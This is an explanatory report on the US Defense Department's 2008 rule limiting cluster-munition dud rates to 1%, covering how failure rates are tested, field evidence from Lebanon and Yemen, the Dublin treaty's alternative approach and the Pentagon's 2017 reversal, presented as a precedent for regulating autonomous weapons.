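# The US 1% dud-rate standard for cluster munitions and its use in the autonomous-weapons debate

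## What the 2008 standard required, and the ban it was meant to replace

In June 2008, the US Defense Department adopted the 1% standard for cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells and rockets that open in the air and scatter smaller explosive charges over an area. The standard required American forces, after 2018, to use only cluster munitions that leave no more than 1% of those charges unexploded. The department cancelled the deadline in November 2017, thirteen months before the rule would have taken full effect.

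The rule is a reliability threshold, which permits a weapon as long as its measured failure rate stays below a stated number. A reliability threshold is also one possible alternative to banning autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Governments have been discussing these systems since 2014 in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the same UN forum in which the United States once sought a milder agreement on cluster munitions. The rule's usefulness as a precedent depends a good deal on what the 1% figure included and what it left out.

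### How the weapon works, and how it fails

A cluster munition is a container, dropped from an aircraft or fired from a gun or launcher, that opens in mid-air and releases from a few dozen to hundreds of submunitions, or bomblets. In many designs, a simple mechanical fuze arms each bomblet by its rate of spin and sets it off on impact or after a delay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019), a briefing for members of Congress. Armies like the weapon because one round can hit many targets at once. Kevin Riordan's *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a legal introduction for the United Nations, gives the example of an enemy airstrip. A big bomb leaves one crater, which a repair crew can quickly fill, while a cluster attack may leave hundreds and close the strip for days.

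The fuze must set off the charge at the right moment and keep it from going off any earlier, and these two requirements conflict. A bomblet that lands in mud, catches in a tree or hits the ground at a bad angle may never get the jolt its fuze needs. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted in *Munitions System Reliability* (2005) that age and poor storage make failure more likely, and that the speed and angle of release can too. A bomblet that fails this way is a dud, and it may still explode when a farmer or a child disturbs it.

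Cluster munitions endanger civilians both during an attack and afterwards. Human Rights Watch's *Time to Take Stock* (2005) describes how US ground troops in Iraq in 2003 tried to destroy a single artillery piece in a civilian neighborhood. They fired a standard volley of six rockets, which spread about 4,000 submunitions over an area with a radius of 0.6 miles. People in that area were at risk even if every fuze worked, and any duds would act as landmines, endangering people who returned later.

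A dud-rate rule limits only the share of bomblets that fail to explode, so a bomblet that explodes as intended in a crowded street counts as a success. Human Rights Watch made a similar point about self-destruct devices, which are back-ups that explode bomblets that failed on impact. It said these devices reduce the number of duds but do nothing about the wide area a strike covers.

Even for duds, a percentage is an incomplete guide, because the weapon releases so many bomblets. The Defense Science Board worked through the case of one rocket launcher firing its full load at 99% reliability:

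12 rockets × 644 submunitions × 0.01 = 77 duds

The board put the area under such a volley at 500 meters by 500 meters, which works out at roughly two duds for every soccer field. It also took a bigger and, in its view, more realistic engagement, with six launchers firing two volleys each at 95% reliability. That leaves over 4,600 duds across three square kilometers, and the board estimated that a demining unit of 300 people would need about five years to clear them. At 1% the same engagement would leave around 930. Fewer people would step on one, but the clearance estimate would barely move, because the board calculated it from the area that deminers have to search. (It did list the density of contamination among the things that affect their pace.)

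### The Cohen policy of 2001

The Pentagon had set a 99% reliability goal before 2008. On 10 January 2001, Defense Secretary William Cohen signed a memo on submunition reliability, which the Defense Science Board later reprinted. Cohen cited the unexploded ordnance left by fighting in Southwest Asia and Kosovo, and wrote that the department's "desire" was to field future submunitions with "a 99% or higher functioning rate".

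The memo was less strict than that figure suggests. It applied only to weapons that reached a full-rate production decision in fiscal year 2005 or later. The services could keep older submunitions until they had fired or replaced them, which exempted almost everything in the arsenal. Cohen also accepted that terrain and weather might push the functioning rate below 99% in the field, and told program managers to weigh the cost of better fuzes against the benefit of fewer duds. A major program unable to comply could seek a waiver from the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers.

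Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* (2010), a profile by a research group that tracks the weapons, reports that American manufacturers struggled to reach 99% reliability within budget, and that after 2005 the country apparently produced only two kinds of cluster munition. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an air-dropped munition whose submunitions use sensors to find vehicles, reportedly met the goal. The M30 guided rocket, an important program, did not meet it, but the Pentagon bought the rocket under a waiver.

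When the Pentagon announced a 1% rule in 2008, Senator Patrick Leahy, who led the efforts in Congress against cluster munitions, told reporters that Cohen had called for a similar reduction by 2005 and that the new policy was "to wait another 10 years", as Fox News reported in *Pentagon to Change Cluster Bomb Policy Amid Pressure*. His complaint is fair about the date but less fair about the content, because Cohen's policy governed what the services bought, while the new one governed what they could use, including old stock.

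### The Gates memo, clause by clause

Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed the memo on 19 June 2008, and the department announced it on 9 July. According to the department's release, *Cluster Munitions Policy Released* (2008), the memo's central clause rules out cluster munitions that "after arming, result in more than one percent unexploded ordnance". The limit applies in all the operational environments where the military means to use the weapon.

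Accounts differ on whether a munition with a dud rate of exactly 1% met the standard. One Congressional Research Service report used both "less than 1%" and "1% or less". The standard ruled out only rates of "more than one percent", so a munition at exactly 1% complied, and "no more than 1%" is the accurate wording, though the difference mattered little in practice.

It is less clear what counted toward the figure. The clause covers ordnance that remains unexploded, so a bomblet that fails on impact and then destroys itself does not count against the weapon. The Pentagon's news service described a stricter test in *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008), saying that 99% of bomblets would have to "explode on contact". A bomblet that drains its battery and goes inert is hard to classify, because it is less dangerous but still unexploded. The words "after arming" seem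 to exclude bomblets whose fuzes never armed, though a deminer who finds one cannot safely assume it is unarmed.

The reference to operational environments was the most demanding part of the rule. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor took it to mean that a weapon's dud rate had to stay within 1% in combat as well as on the test range, and American diplomats gave allies the same reading. The State Department's *Q&A on New DoD Cluster Munitions Policy*, a cable of July 2008, explained that each armed service would verify its own weapons, include results from actual use, and take "remedial action" if a munition failed to meet the standard. No outside body had a role in verification. The services would also have had to develop a way to measure failure rates in combat, since the Defense Science Board had found three years earlier that the United States had no systematic method for doing so.

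After 2018, the military would no longer be allowed to use any munition that did not meet the standard. The Congressional Research Service called the requirement "unwaiverable", which was Gates's sharpest departure from Cohen's policy. Commanders and the services could not waive it, but a later secretary of defense could replace it with a new memo. The State Department explained the ten-year delay to allies by saying that the military could not give up the capabilities of its existing weapons until it had replacements, which would take a number of years to develop and buy.

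Until the deadline, forces could keep using munitions that failed the test, but only with approval from a combatant commander, the senior officer responsible for a region or a military function. The approval requirement took effect immediately.

The 2008 policy allowed the department to transfer non-compliant munitions through 2018 to foreign governments that agreed not to use them after that year. After 2018 it would transfer only compliant ones, except for destruction, training and work on clearance methods. The Cluster Munition Coalition, the campaign behind the international ban, objected in *U.S. Out of Step with Allies with Hollow "New" Cluster Bomb Policy* (2008) that Congress had already prohibited such transfers. Congress had done so in December 2007 and kept renewing the prohibition, so the permission probably had no effect.

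In the export law, Congress used the same 1% wording as Gates and added a condition. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Guidance on the Sale of Cluster Munitions* (2011) reproduces the condition, which requires the buyer to agree to use the weapons only against clearly defined military targets, and never where civilians are known to be present or normally live. This addresses the danger during the attack. Gates's 1% clause set no similar condition for American forces, beyond the general law of war.

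Gates gave the services until 19 June 2009 to start removing munitions that exceeded their planning needs from the active inventory, and told them to dismantle those munitions as money and industrial capacity allowed. The order covered only surplus munitions, so an unreliable weapon that planners still wanted could stay until 2018. A 2004 Pentagon count, cited by Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, listed about 5.5 million cluster munitions containing some 728 million submunitions. Only 3,099 of the munitions were Sensor Fuzed Weapons, so if the standard had taken effect with that arsenal still in place, well over 99% of it would have become unusable.

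The memo ended by calling "blanket elimination" of cluster munitions unacceptable. The department defended this position on humanitarian as well as military grounds. It argued that if an enemy placed a military target on the roof of an occupied building, a spray of bomblets could kill fewer civilians than one large bomb. It added that cluster munitions accounted for fewer than 400 of the 5,759 reported casualties from explosive remnants of war in 2006. The rooftop argument is plausible for that situation, but the casualty figure is weaker evidence because it covers only people hurt by leftover munitions after the fighting. Human Rights Watch, which also counted casualties from the strikes themselves, had concluded that no other weapon used by the US-led coalition in Iraq in 2003 caused more civilian casualties. It also reported that American field commanders there had asked for a single-warhead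 rocket as an alternative to cluster munitions.

### What the Dublin negotiators chose instead

The Defense Department's release called the policy "a viable alternative" to a complete ban, clearly a reference to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 111 states had adopted in Dublin on 30 May 2008, less than three weeks before Gates signed the policy. Norway had started the negotiations in Oslo in February 2007, outside the CCW, after Israel's war with Hezbollah the previous summer left thousands of duds in Lebanese fields, schools and markets. The United States did not take part, but it lobbied its allies hard to protect joint military operations. Parties to the treaty may not use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, and must destroy their stocks within eight years, with extensions in some cases.

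A failure-rate test was under discussion throughout the negotiations. Riordan recounts that states that wanted to keep the weapons proposed restrictions based on technical reliability, such as a failure rate of less than 1%. Supporters of a ban replied that such rates came from perfect test conditions that rarely occur in combat. Soldiers fire in haste or panic, and bomblets land on soft soil or roofs, fall through foliage, or lose speed in the blast of those that landed just before. That June, the Congressional Research Service, which had no stake in the treaty, suggested that 99% reliability might be achievable in a laboratory but questioned whether it was feasible elsewhere.

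The negotiators therefore left reliability out of the definition. The treaty covers any conventional munition that disperses explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, however modern or dependable it is. It excludes some things that nobody had complained of, such as flares, smoke and chaff. The one exclusion for weapons that attack targets on the ground is Article 2(2)(c), and a munition must meet all five of its conditions:

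- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Summaries sometimes join these with "or", which makes the exclusion look far wider than it is.

An inspector can check most of this list by opening the weapon. Counting and weighing submunitions requires no battlefield data and no agreement about which soil to test on. The list also addresses the danger during the attack, since a munition with nine submunitions that each look for a vehicle cannot hit a whole neighborhood. However, the treaty sets no limit on how often the excluded weapons may fail, so the criteria are only a proxy for low harm. Because of the cap on numbers, one munition would leave at most nine duds even if every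 fuze and every back-up failed.

Some weapons are classified differently under the two approaches. In 2011 the Defense Security Cooperation Agency named the Sensor Fuzed Weapon as the only American cluster munition that met the 1% test. It carries ten submunitions, each of which releases four smaller sensor-guided charges, and that number alone is enough to put it under the treaty's ban. The State Department told allies that the United States regarded the German SMArt 155 artillery shell as a cluster munition, but it is not one under the Dublin definition.

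Brian Rappert and Richard Moyes, in *The Prohibition of Cluster Munitions* (2009), pointed out that the definition placed the burden of justification on states that wanted to keep a weapon. It began with the whole category, so a state had to explain why a particular weapon would not cause the harms for which the others were being banned. The five conditions are what survived that argument. Negotiators could have read the stated aim of the Oslo talks, to prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", as an instruction to find the bad types, and campaigners would then have had to produce evidence against one model after another. Gates started from the opposite presumption, that cluster munitions are legitimate weapons with a technical defect that engineers can reduce.

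### The protocol that failed

The United States also wanted an international agreement, but on its own terms and in the CCW, because the CCW included the major military powers. American officials claimed that some 90% of the world's cluster munitions belonged to states that were in the CCW but outside the Dublin treaty. Human Rights Watch answered that nobody could know this, because most states with stockpiles had not disclosed how many they held. Still, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel had all stayed out of the Dublin talks, which left an obvious gap in the treaty's coverage.

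The CCW works by consensus, so a minority can block an agreement. In November 2008 the delegates had a draft protocol that would have phased in technical improvements to the weapons. In *Guidance on Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), a cable to its embassies, the State Department said the talks had come "very close" and blamed states that held out for provisions like those of the Dublin treaty. The United States also made firm demands. In the talks of 2009 and 2010, it insisted on a transition period and opposed any deadline for destroying stockpiles. Negotiations continued on a further draft until the review conference of November 2011, where the parties again failed to agree.

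On 25 November 2011 the Obama administration announced that it would keep applying the 2008 policy. Congress had written the 1% figure into its export restrictions, but the standard for American forces' own use of cluster munitions now came only from Gates's memo.

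## How a dud rate is measured, and why field results were worse

Testers on a firing range can calculate a dud rate because they know how many submunitions a weapon released and how many failed to explode. After a war, the army that fired the weapons may know how many submunitions it released, and deminers later learn how many failed, but nobody is required to combine the two counts. The Congressional Research Service noted that some manufacturers claimed failure rates of 2% to 5%, while mine-clearance specialists frequently reported 10% to 30%. Part of that gap comes from how armies test.

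### What happens in an acceptance test

In an acceptance test, an army fires a sample of its stock to decide whether the rest is good enough to keep. Norway ran an unusually careful one in September 2006 on the M85, a small Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct device. Norway had set itself a dud-rate limit of 1%, and the rate in an earlier British trial of the same bomblet was 2.3%. King, Dullum and Østern (2007) describe the Norwegian test in *M85*.

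Gun crews fired 192 shells, each carrying 49 bomblets, from 17 and 21 kilometers away at a nearly flat field of sand and gravel measuring 400 by 600 meters. Acoustic and optical sensors recorded when and where each bomblet exploded, which showed whether the impact fuze or the self-destruct device had set it off. A bomb-disposal team then searched the field. Of the 9,408 bomblets, 104 were duds, a rate of 1.11%. After the test, Norway extended a moratorium on using the weapon.

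That average combines results from two propellant loads. With four propellant modules, 58 of 6,272 bomblets failed, or 0.92%. With five, 46 of 3,136 failed, or 1.47%. More propellant makes the shell spin faster, so the bomblets leave it more violently and damage one another's fuzes. The weapon's dud rate was therefore above or below 1% depending on how much propellant the crew used. British, German, Israeli and Swiss guns with longer barrels can take a sixth module, which Norway could not test.

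The result also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. Only 9 of the 104 duds were armed, meaning that the fuze had moved into its firing position. The manufacturer, Israel Military Industries, advertised a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which counts only armed duds. By that measure, the Norwegian result falls from 1.11% to about 0.1%. The American standard covered ordnance left unexploded "after arming". On a literal reading, a bomblet that failed Norway's limit would easily have met the Pentagon's.

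Norwegian scientists then tested whether unarmed duds were harmless. They put 133 duds from two types of bomblet into cement mixers for up to half an hour to imitate rough handling and transport. They expected no explosions but recorded 32.

Armies and manufacturers usually count the duds themselves, and few publish the details. The British defense ministry measured a dud rate of 2.3% in a trial, combined it with factory tests that had produced 0.74%, and announced an overall rate of 1.9%.

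### What changes outside the range

An M85 weighs only about 300 grams and lands at about 40 meters per second, which makes it especially sensitive to mud and branches. Ove Dullum, a Norwegian defense scientist and co-author of the M85 study, explained the problem at an expert meeting that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) hosted in Montreux in April 2007. Before Norway built its gravel range, it tested an American submunition on uneven ground with vegetation, and in one case more than 60% failed, according to the ICRC's *Report of the Expert Meeting* (2007). Dullum added that if Norway regularly tested that way, it would have a serious problem with unexploded bomblets of its own.

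Not all vegetation has this effect. In 1999 Norwegian testers planted spruce trees on the gravel range and found no difference. But olive trees in Lebanon caught large numbers of bomblets by the ribbons that steady their fall. Another country's representative at Montreux reported dropping inert bomblets from a helicopter onto vegetation, where more failed than on hard ground but fewer than in Lebanon.

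Release height matters because a bomblet needs time to slow down, turn nose-down and arm. Crews set the shell to open 400 to 600 meters up. If it opens below about 200 meters, the bomblets hit faster and at a slant, and some may not have armed. On a steep hillside, a small map-reading error can make the shell open that low.

The effects of age and storage are harder to test. The burning compounds in a self-destruct delay deteriorate, as do glues and lubricants. Lee Springer, a US Army fuze specialist, told the Montreux meeting that no test can adequately substitute for actual aging. Switzerland samples its stock every year for this reason. In 2006, Israel attacked Lebanon with American cluster bombs that had been loaded in the early 1970s. Clearance teams found one whose warranty had expired in June 1973.

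A gravel range also rarely tests the self-destruct device, because the impact fuze nearly always works there. In the Norwegian trial, only 35 of the 9,408 self-destruct devices were needed, and 9 of those failed. If the impact fuze failed on one in five armed bomblets on soft ground, a self-destruct device that worked three times in four would still leave 5% of the armed bomblets as duds.

### How many bomblets a test needs

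Even on a single surface, a small test proves little. Suppose a munition's true dud rate is exactly 1%. Each bomblet then has a 0.99 chance of working, and the chance that *n* bomblets in a row all work is 0.99 to the power *n*. A tester who wants 95% confidence needs a result that such a munition would produce less than 5% of the time:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

So 299 bomblets without a single dud are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 1%. If the tester wants to allow one dud, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one failure as well:

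0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ < 0.05

With one dud, the smallest sample that satisfies this is 473 bomblets. Two duds require 628 and three require 773, and a test of 10,000 can have at most 83 duds. A munition therefore has to have a dud rate noticeably below 1% in the test to prove that it meets the standard. Norway's result with the smaller charge, 0.92%, does not qualify, because a munition with a true rate of exactly 1% would do that well or better about three times in ten.

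A strict test with a small sample can also reject weapons that meet the standard. A munition with a true dud rate of 0.5%, half the maximum the standard allows, has only a 22% chance of producing no duds in a test of 299 bomblets. Larger samples reduce this problem but cost more. King and colleagues judged that a statistically meaningful live-fire test of sensor-fuzed weapons would be prohibitively expensive.

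Testers can also mislead themselves by extending a test. If they plan to stop after 299 trials but continue to 473 when they find one dud, a bad munition gets a second chance to pass. A munition with a true dud rate of 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, so testers need to fix the sample size before they start.

The formula also assumes that bomblets fail independently. But bomblets from one shell share the same spin and release height, and when one explodes early, its fragments can damage the others. Seven M85 shells carry more than 299 bomblets, so a test of 299 bomblets can have a sample size of only seven for faults that affect a whole shell.

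The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance variation among bomblets of the same kind, fired in the same way at the same ground. The true dud rate changes between gravel and an olive grove, and firing more bomblets at gravel won't show what it is in the grove. The American standard was not limited to one kind of ground. Testing just four surfaces, three propellant charges and two ages of stock would involve 24 combinations. At 299 bomblets each, the tests would require 7,176 bomblets with no duds.

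### The M85 in southern Lebanon

Israel fired M85s during its 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006, which let researchers compare test results with combat results. Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian mine-clearance group, published the study by King and colleagues. Norway's foreign ministry, which was leading the push for a treaty, paid for the study. Both organizations had a stake in the findings, so the method deserves a close look.

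Israel did not release its firing records, so the researchers worked out how many bomblets had landed by counting what the shells left behind. This included empty casings, impact craters, the base sections that fall off in flight, the plates that push the bomblets out, packing material and ribbons. Clearance teams searched the surface and then the soil to a depth of 20 centimeters, and photographed and mapped each dud. The evidence was good enough to calculate a dud rate at three sites.

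| Site | Shells | Bomblets released | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | 4 at most | 196 at most | 19 | at least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The researchers made choices that kept these figures down. At the first site, they assumed there were four shells, though three was more likely. At the third, they left out 43 duds from three other shells that had opened too low or not at all. Including those would have raised the rate for the whole site to 25%.

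Chris Clark, head of the UN clearance program in southern Lebanon, shared early results at Montreux. He had estimated a failure rate of 5% to 10%, but several participants doubted that anyone could determine the rate by counting objects on the ground. Clark replied that his teams had also counted casings and detonation holes, and that the exact figure mattered less than the fact that it was above 1%. Dullum agreed that counting was difficult months after a war, at sites the public had been able to enter, and at that stage would say only that the rate was probably above 5%.

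A more serious problem is selection. Researchers heard about a site only because someone had found duds there, so the sample omits any shells that left none. The 10% figure could well be too high as an average for the whole war, and King and colleagues did not offer it as one. But this bias is much less likely to be large enough to make the 1% claim true. The three sites produced 42 duds from eight shells. For the overall rate to be 1%, another 78 shells would have had to leave no duds, and at three further sites the researchers found too many duds for a 1% rate to be plausible.

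Philipp Marti, speaking for the Swiss Army, said he had no technical information about Lebanon but considered the Swiss version of the M85 safer, mainly because of changes to its pyrotechnics. In about 20 years of trials, the Swiss had fired some 70,000 bomblets and recorded a dud rate below 2%. King and colleagues answered that minor changes would not affect most of the ways the bomblet fails. They counted at least 20 things that could go wrong before it was armed, and neither the impact fuze nor the self-destruct device can work until then. The fuze and the self-destruct device also share a detonator. About half of the duds in Lebanon were armed, so both devices had failed in those bomblets.

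The M85 did better than the older bomblets. Clark commonly found failure rates of 15% in a near-identical model without the self-destruct device. King and colleagues called the field conditions favorable, with fairly new ammunition and mostly hard, lightly vegetated ground, whereas Clark described many of the target areas as thick with trees and bushes. If King and colleagues are right, the M85 would fail more often elsewhere.

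### The Sensor Fuzed Weapon in Yemen

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, the one American cluster munition that the Pentagon said met its standard, releases charges that scan the ground for a vehicle as they fall. A charge that finds one fires a slug of metal down through the vehicle's roof. Jenzen-Jones (2021) explains in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* that most weapons of this type have a device to destroy a charge that finds nothing, and many also have a battery that soon goes flat. Jenzen-Jones also notes that older models have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, a weakness that a dud rate does not measure.

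Textron, the manufacturer, claimed that the weapon was more than 99.6% reliable, based on combat use and over 600 operational tests (quoted in Common Dreams, 2016). The United States had sold it to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In February 2016, Human Rights Watch published evidence of its use in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition was fighting, and cited many cases in which it had failed to explode.

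The duds found in Yemen are weaker evidence than the count in Lebanon, because they come without a total number of charges dropped. Each bomb releases 40 charges, so a weapon that met the 1% standard exactly would leave about two duds for every five bombs. Finding duds doesn't show that the weapon missed the standard unless we also know how many bombs fell. The discoveries do count against the idea that the back-up devices left nothing behind. In Progressive Charlestown's *War crimes and profit for Rhode Island* (2016), a Textron spokesman said that the bombs had passed rigorous inspection before delivery and that the company was not responsible for where a buyer dropped them, but neither point establishes the failure rate in Yemen.

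The US government restricted sales that year but did not withdraw the figure. By late May 2016, the Obama administration had suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia after evidence of civilian casualties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages US arms sales, also added reporting requirements for future buyers. DSCA still described the weapons as having a "Confirmed 99% or Higher Tested Rate" in the title of that order, *Revision of the Mandatory Note for Sales of Cluster Munitions*. In August, Textron told investors it had stopped making the weapon, citing reduced orders and the political environment, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor.

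### Why a rate is not a quantity of harm

Israeli media reports suggested that Israel had fired about four million bomblets into southern Lebanon in 2006. UN clearance staff thought 25% was a realistic failure rate across all types, which would mean about a million duds. A 1% rate would still have left about 40,000, a point Norwegian People's Aid repeated in September 2025 when it re-released *M85* with a new foreword.

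Cluster munitions leave far more duds than single-warhead weapons with the same failure rate. Norwegian People's Aid used an American missile to illustrate this in response to the argument, sometimes made by armies, that every weapon leaves duds. The missile comes in two versions, one with a single warhead and one with 950 bomblets. If both had a failure rate of 10%, 500 missiles of the first version would leave 50 duds and 500 of the second would leave 47,500.

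The harm also depends on where the duds lie. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies dropped cluster munitions mainly on Iraqi troops in open desert. Clearance teams recorded more than 95,000 unexploded bomblets in the American sector of Kuwait alone. Colin King told the Montreux meeting that the duds had little impact on civilians, though many allied soldiers and clearance workers became casualties. In Lebanon, the bomblets landed among villages and farms. Human Rights Watch reported that 20 of the 38.7 square kilometers that deminers had confirmed as contaminated were agricultural land. People there had to leave their crops or walk among the duds.

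A low advertised rate may also encourage an army to use a weapon more, or less carefully. British forces fired 102,802 M85 bomblets in Iraq in 2003, mostly around Basra, and commanders assumed that 0.74% of them, about 760, would fail. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there remembered two to four duds per shell, which suggests a total between 4,000 and 8,000. His account is anecdotal, but Human Rights Watch concluded that the promise of a low failure rate had "lulled" the British into taking less care.

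### 2.35% or 14%

The same dispute came up in July 2023, when the United States decided to send cluster shells to Ukraine. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, said five tests between 1998 and 2020 gave confidence that the dud rate was below 2.35% (Miller, Copp and Baldor, 2023, *White House defends giving cluster bombs to Ukraine*). Critics cited an older estimate of 14% for this family of shells. An earlier Human Rights Watch list gave 3% for both main American types.

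The figures probably describe different shells. Kahl meant the most modern ones, chosen for their low dud rate, while the older estimate covers a family of shells the United States had made over many years. Test conditions could account for the rest of the gap. The 14% estimate is six times the Pentagon's figure, and the M85's results on Norwegian gravel and in Lebanese fields differed by even more. Without the sample sizes, the type of ground and the definition of a dud, outsiders cannot tell how much the shells and the test conditions each contribute.

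Israel fired one of the two types, the M483A1, into Lebanon in 2006. Its bomblets, which have no self-destruct device, made up 36% of the duds that clearance teams had found by the following April. Clark reported that many of them had armed correctly and then failed even on concrete or rock. This field evidence doesn't give a dud rate, but it is a reason to doubt that results from hard ground fully reflect performance in the field.

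Both figures are well above 1%, but they imply very different numbers of duds. The M483A1 shell carries 88 bomblets, according to Moczydłowski's *Tipping A Broken Scale*. If Ukraine fired 100,000 of these shells, a dud rate of 2.35% would leave about 207,000 duds, and 14% would leave about 1.2 million.

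## Why the Pentagon dropped the requirement, and what followed

On 30 November 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed a memo that replaced the Gates policy. It let American forces keep using their old cluster munitions after 2018 and set no deadline for stopping. The 1% standard became one of three ways for a newly bought munition to qualify.

### What the memo changed and what it kept

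Under Gates, forces could use substandard munitions with a combatant commander's approval until the end of 2018. Shanahan kept this arrangement but removed the end date. The services would retire the old munitions only after fielding enough better ones, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the memo set no deadline for this. Shanahan asked the department to reach its goals "as rapidly as industry can support." The annual budget review would be used to assess whether the services were doing enough.

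According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, commanders may use the old stock only in "extreme situations". But in the clauses it lists, the words "in extremis" apply only to accepting substandard munitions from someone else. The clause on using existing stock requires only the commander's approval.

Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2020) sets out the test for new purchases. A munition has to meet at least one of these criteria:

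- no more than 1% of its submunitions fail to detonate once the weapon has properly dispensed them;
- every submunition has a set of four safety features;
- the Convention on Cluster Munitions, as it stood on the date of the memo, does not prohibit the munition.

The first criterion is close to Gates's rule, but Gates counted bomblets "after arming", while Shanahan counted them from release. This makes the test stricter, because it includes bomblets that never armed. The word "properly" makes the test looser, because it seems to leave out shells that open too low or not at all, like the three that left 43 duds at one site in Lebanon.

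To qualify by the second route, a submunition needs an internal power source without which it cannot arm or explode, and an electronic self-destruct device in addition to its main fuze. If both the fuze and the device fail, the submunition must deactivate itself within 15 minutes, for example by draining its battery. A submunition that never armed must also not arm or explode when someone handles it.

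These features address weaknesses, including the unarmed duds that went off in Norway's cement mixers. But the second route sets no maximum failure rate or limit on the number of submunitions. A shell with 88 of these bomblets could qualify even if 5% failed to explode, as long as the duds became inert on schedule.

The third route is to buy weapons that fall outside the definition of a cluster munition in a treaty the United States had refused to join. In April 2018 the Army ordered 1,250 BONUS artillery shells, each containing two sensor-fuzed submunitions, from a Swedish company. By March 2020 the order had grown to 3,379 shells for $245 million, or about $72,500 a shell. At that price, replacing 100,000 old shells one for one would cost over $7 billion.

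### The reasons, stated and inferred

Shanahan's main argument was military need. He wrote that cluster munitions work well against massed troops, scattered targets and targets whose exact position is unknown. He added that opponents had developed methods "specifically designed to limit our ability to project power". The Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions* (2017) quotes his warning against losing a "qualitative and quantitative competitive advantage" over "potential adversaries". Shanahan and Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, named North Korea in public remarks the following year. Ryan Boone, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, pointed to Russia. The phrase about projecting power could refer to China, but that is an inference.

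The Congressional Research Service suggested that cluster munitions might be losing their relevance, as chemical weapons did between the world wars. Only about 10% of the ordnance used in the 1991 Gulf War was precision-guided, and by the 2003 invasion of Iraq the ratio had nearly reversed. American forces had also managed without cluster munitions since 2003, apart from one attack in Yemen in 2009. But they spent most of those years fighting insurgents, who rarely mass in the open, so that experience is weak evidence of whether they would need cluster munitions in a war in Korea.

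Officials also cited the lack of replacements, which they explained in two different ways. A Pentagon spokesman told Reuters that safety technology had not progressed enough (*U.S. military to indefinitely delay ban on cluster bombs*). Shanahan blamed "several years of budgets that under-invested in replacement systems". If money was the obstacle, the department and Congress were partly responsible for the lack of replacements.

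The spending record suggests that money was at least part of the reason the Pentagon dropped the requirement. In December 2008, six months after Gates signed his memo, the Army decided to stop buying a bomblet warhead for its guided rocket because up to 5% of the bomblets failed. It then paid for a warhead without submunitions as part of a $1.3 billion effort to replace its older cluster rockets. Human Rights Watch found only another $118 million set aside for research into replacement technology, spread over fiscal years 2017 to 2021, well past the 2018 deadline. Yet the Pentagon had estimated that more than 80% of its cluster munitions were in the Army's artillery stockpile, and the new rocket warhead was not a direct substitute for those.

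The department also argued that withdrawing the old stock would leave "a critical capability gap" and risk "much greater military and civilian casualties", as Inside Defense's *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions* reported. Withdrawal would certainly have left a gap in the inventory, since only the Sensor Fuzed Weapon met the standard, but it is less clear how much of that inventory the military needed. According to a Pentagon letter of August 2017 that Human Rights Watch saw, the department had destroyed munitions containing 406.7 million submunitions since 2008 and had removed another 324.3 million from the active inventory as "excess and obsolete". The total is slightly more than the entire 2004 count, which apparently left out stocks held abroad.

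Those numbers are also evidence in favor of the Gates policy. By late 2017, the 29 treaty members that had finished eliminating their stocks had destroyed a total of 175 million submunitions, and the United States had destroyed more than twice as many. But the United States had started with far more, and it would have had to dispose of many of them anyway because of their age.

One inferred reason for dropping the requirement is the end of Sensor Fuzed Weapon production. When Textron stopped making the weapon in 2016, the country lost its only producer of a munition that the Pentagon considered compliant. This was probably not decisive, because the Pentagon had last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007 and Textron had been building for foreign buyers. The weapon was also dropped from aircraft and designed to attack vehicles, so it could not have replaced artillery shells.

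### A distant deadline and a single signature

When Gates set the deadline, it was ten and a half years away, and the administration he served had seven months left. His successors would have to fund the replacements, and they could put off that decision for years without breaking the rule. The policy had no funded milestones to show whether the replacements were on schedule.

The services did meet the policy's one early deadline, for removing surplus munitions by June 2009. That was much easier than improving the shells, because planners had no use for the surplus. Their success therefore doesn't prove that earlier deadlines would have produced better shells, though such deadlines would at least have exposed the shortfall while there was still time to spend money on it.

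After the reversal, senior Pentagon officials told Human Rights Watch that the 2018 deadline had been "an aspirational goal". The requirement was supposed to be unwaivable, but it had been set by a memo, so Shanahan could replace it with another memo.

A law would have been harder to undo. In April 2017, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Patrick Leahy introduced a bill to prohibit American forces from using cluster munitions with a dud rate above 1%, or any cluster munitions where civilians were known to be present. The bill went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and had not become law when Shanahan signed his memo seven months later.

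In 2019 the Congressional Research Service asked whether the Pentagon and its suppliers would lose interest in safer munitions without a deadline. Work continued. The Army spent $27.5 million between 2018 and 2020 on a program to replace its artillery bomblets, and it requested $41 million for 2021. But with no deadline, commanders could keep using the old shells for as long as the program took.

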